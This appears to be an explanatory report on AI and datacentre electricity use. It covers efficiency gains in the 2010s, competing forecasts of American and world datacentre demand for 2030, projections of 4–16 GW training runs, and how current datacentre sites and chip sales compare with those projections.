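| GPUs per project | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Power per GPU, with server and building | 400 W | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Share of the year in use | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Electricity a year | 0.09 TWh | 1.2 TWh | 12.6 TWh |

The middle estimate is about four times the energy of the Grok 4 run and a sixth of OpenAI's estimated use in 2025. It equals 0.25% of the world's datacentre electricity. The low and high cases are unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the middle estimate is still only accurate to within a factor of ten or so. Even the high case is under 3% of the datacentre total.

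### Why electricity use stayed flat in the 2010s

Datacentres used only slightly more energy in 2018 than in 2010 despite far greater computing capacity, so energy per unit of computing fell by about five-sixths. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* attributes this to better equipment, fuller use of each server, lower PUE and the move from companies' own server rooms to large cloud datacentres.

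A hypothetical company could cut its power draw to about a sixth by consolidating its servers and moving to the cloud, without using better chips. It has ten servers that each draw 150 watts when idle and 300 at full load, and each is busy 10% of the time. If power rises in proportion to load, each server draws 165 watts on average and the ten draw 1,650. Virtualisation, software that lets one machine do the work of several, can put all of this work on two servers that are each 50% busy and draw 225 watts, or 450 in total. If the company also moves from a server room with a PUE of 2.0 to a cloud datacentre with a PUE of 1.2, its total draw falls from 3,300 watts to 540.

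A company can move out of its old server rooms only once, and the large AI developers never had any. Their datacentres were efficient from the start. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for American facilities with AI equipment in 2024, so eliminating all cooling and electrical losses would save only 13% of their electricity. Ordinary datacentres have more room to improve, since the average across all American sites was 1.45, but most of the growth is elsewhere.

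Keeping servers busy, the other old way to save electricity, is still partly available. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers used for training are about 80% busy, but that inference servers, which respond to users, will reach only 20% by 2030 because companies must install enough for the busiest hours. If a server draws 76% of its rated power when working, the highest share that Newkirk and colleagues measured, and 20% when idle, a training server averages 65% of its rated power and an inference server 31%. The inference server would use more than half of its electricity while idle.

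### Forecasts for all datacentres

Smith and colleagues expect American datacentres to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with AI servers accounting for 55% of the datacentre total. Their range runs from 521 to 843 TWh. The biggest uncertainty they tested was how heavily inference servers are used. Raising both idle power and utilisation to 30% for these servers increased the total by 21%, while cutting chip shipments by 15% reduced it by 11%.

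| Forecast | American datacentres in 2030 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | 649 TWh (521–843) | Servers and chips that manufacturers expect to ship |
| EPRI, 2026 | 383–793 TWh | Announced and current building projects |
| IEA, 2025 | 426 TWh | Shipments, within a model of world energy |

Mytton, who reviewed 258 earlier estimates of datacentre energy use, doubts the high-end scenarios because companies have a strong financial reason to improve efficiency. However, the Berkeley laboratory's previous forecast has so far remained consistent with its newer one. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) forecast 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, and the new edition's main estimate for that year is 464 TWh.

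More efficient chips would hardly change Smith and colleagues' forecast. They treat every future high-end GPU as a B300, because the market forecasts they use are based on the amount of silicon rather than computing capacity, and power rises with silicon area. They assume that if Rubin's successors do more operations per joule, the chips will do more work with the same electricity. They also expect training to fall to about 20% of AI server power by 2030, which would still be about 71 TWh a year in the United States (649 × 0.55 × 0.2), before cooling.

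The IEA projects that datacentres worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of all electricity, and that use at AI-focused datacentres will triple from its 2025 level. This is hard to reconcile with Smith and colleagues' forecast, whose American total would be two-thirds of the IEA's world total. The IEA expects shortages to slow construction in the next few years, including a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which it thinks will last until at least the end of 2027.

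Inference is the hardest part to predict. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI text query would use under 4 TWh a year. But generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query.

### Training runs of 4 to 16 gigawatts

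The largest single training runs are a special case, because one run can need a huge amount of power in one place. In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 GW, up from just over 100 megawatts. The forecast rests on three growth rates:

- Compute grows 4 to 5 times a year.
- Energy efficiency grows by 40% a year for leading chips, or 26% for a broader set, with some further help from shorter number formats.
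- Run length grows by 10–20% a year, down from 26–50% in the past.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 40% and run length 15%, power grows 2.8-fold a year (4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15). The published range is 2.2 to 2.9, and the lower figure comes from extrapolating the past trend in measured power. The table shows how changing one input for five years affects the forecast.

| Change | Effect on power in 2030 | Range becomes |
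|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 55% a year instead of 40% | × 0.6 | 2.4–10 GW |
| Efficiency grows 22% a year instead of 40% | × 2.0 | 8–32 GW |
| Run length stops growing | × 2.0 | 8–32 GW |
| Compute grows 4-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold | × 0.55 | 2.2–9 GW |
| Compute grows 3-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold | × 0.13 | 0.5–2 GW |

The forecast depends most on how fast compute grows. At this rate, chips would have to become 3.9 times as efficient each year (4.5 ÷ 1.15) to stop power from growing, which is not plausible. If compute grew more slowly, the forecast could fall to the size of existing sites.

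There is good reason to expect a slowdown before long. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's total, and these growth rates continue, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion. The assumption about run length could also prove wrong in a way that slows growth. Epoch AI notes that developers who don't want longer runs may settle for less compute instead of building larger clusters.

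### Sites under construction and chip sales

Datacentres have so far exceeded the forecast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Cooling and electrical losses add about a fifth, so New Carlisle can draw roughly 1,200 megawatts in total and Fairwater would draw about 2,700.

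If the forecast's growth rates are applied backward from 2030, the largest training run should draw about 0.2 GW in 2026 and between 0.8 and 1.9 GW in 2028. New Carlisle already has several times the power the largest 2026 run should need, and Fairwater would have enough for the high case in 2028. A developer can also spread one run over several sites, as Google DeepMind has done. However, having enough power at a site does not mean that anyone will use the whole site to train one model.

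Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the power of the largest single site, which has been growing at close to the lowest rate in the forecast's range. Current plans imply slower growth. Going from New Carlisle's present size to Fairwater's by the second quarter of 2028 means doubling about every 16 months instead of every ten. The dataset includes only projects where construction has started, so a bigger site could still appear. Even at the slower pace, the largest site would reach nearly 8 GW by mid-2030.

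These sites can also be used to test the efficiency assumption. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing that by the growth in electrical power gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, close to the forecast's 40%. Both figures are based on rated speeds.

Chip sales fit the upper half of the range less well. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, the power that newly sold chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.2- to 2.9-fold in the forecast for the largest run. The largest run would therefore take a rising share of the world's AI power, up from about 0.4% in 2025 (just over 0.1 GW of 30 GW). Epoch AI and EPRI considered a total of more than 100 GW plausible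 by 2030, and at 100 GW the largest run would take 4% to 16%.

Five developers each training a model at 16 GW at the same time would use 80 of the forecast 100 GW, leaving 20 GW for all experiments, all users and every other company. At 4 GW each, they would use 20 GW. The total could well exceed 100 GW, because the stock of chips is growing quickly. If its computing power triples again in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, AI chips would need roughly 60 GW by the end of that year. But a 16 GW run in 2030 would still require either a far larger industry than the forecast assumed or a developer that gives one model a much bigger share of its chips than any has so far.
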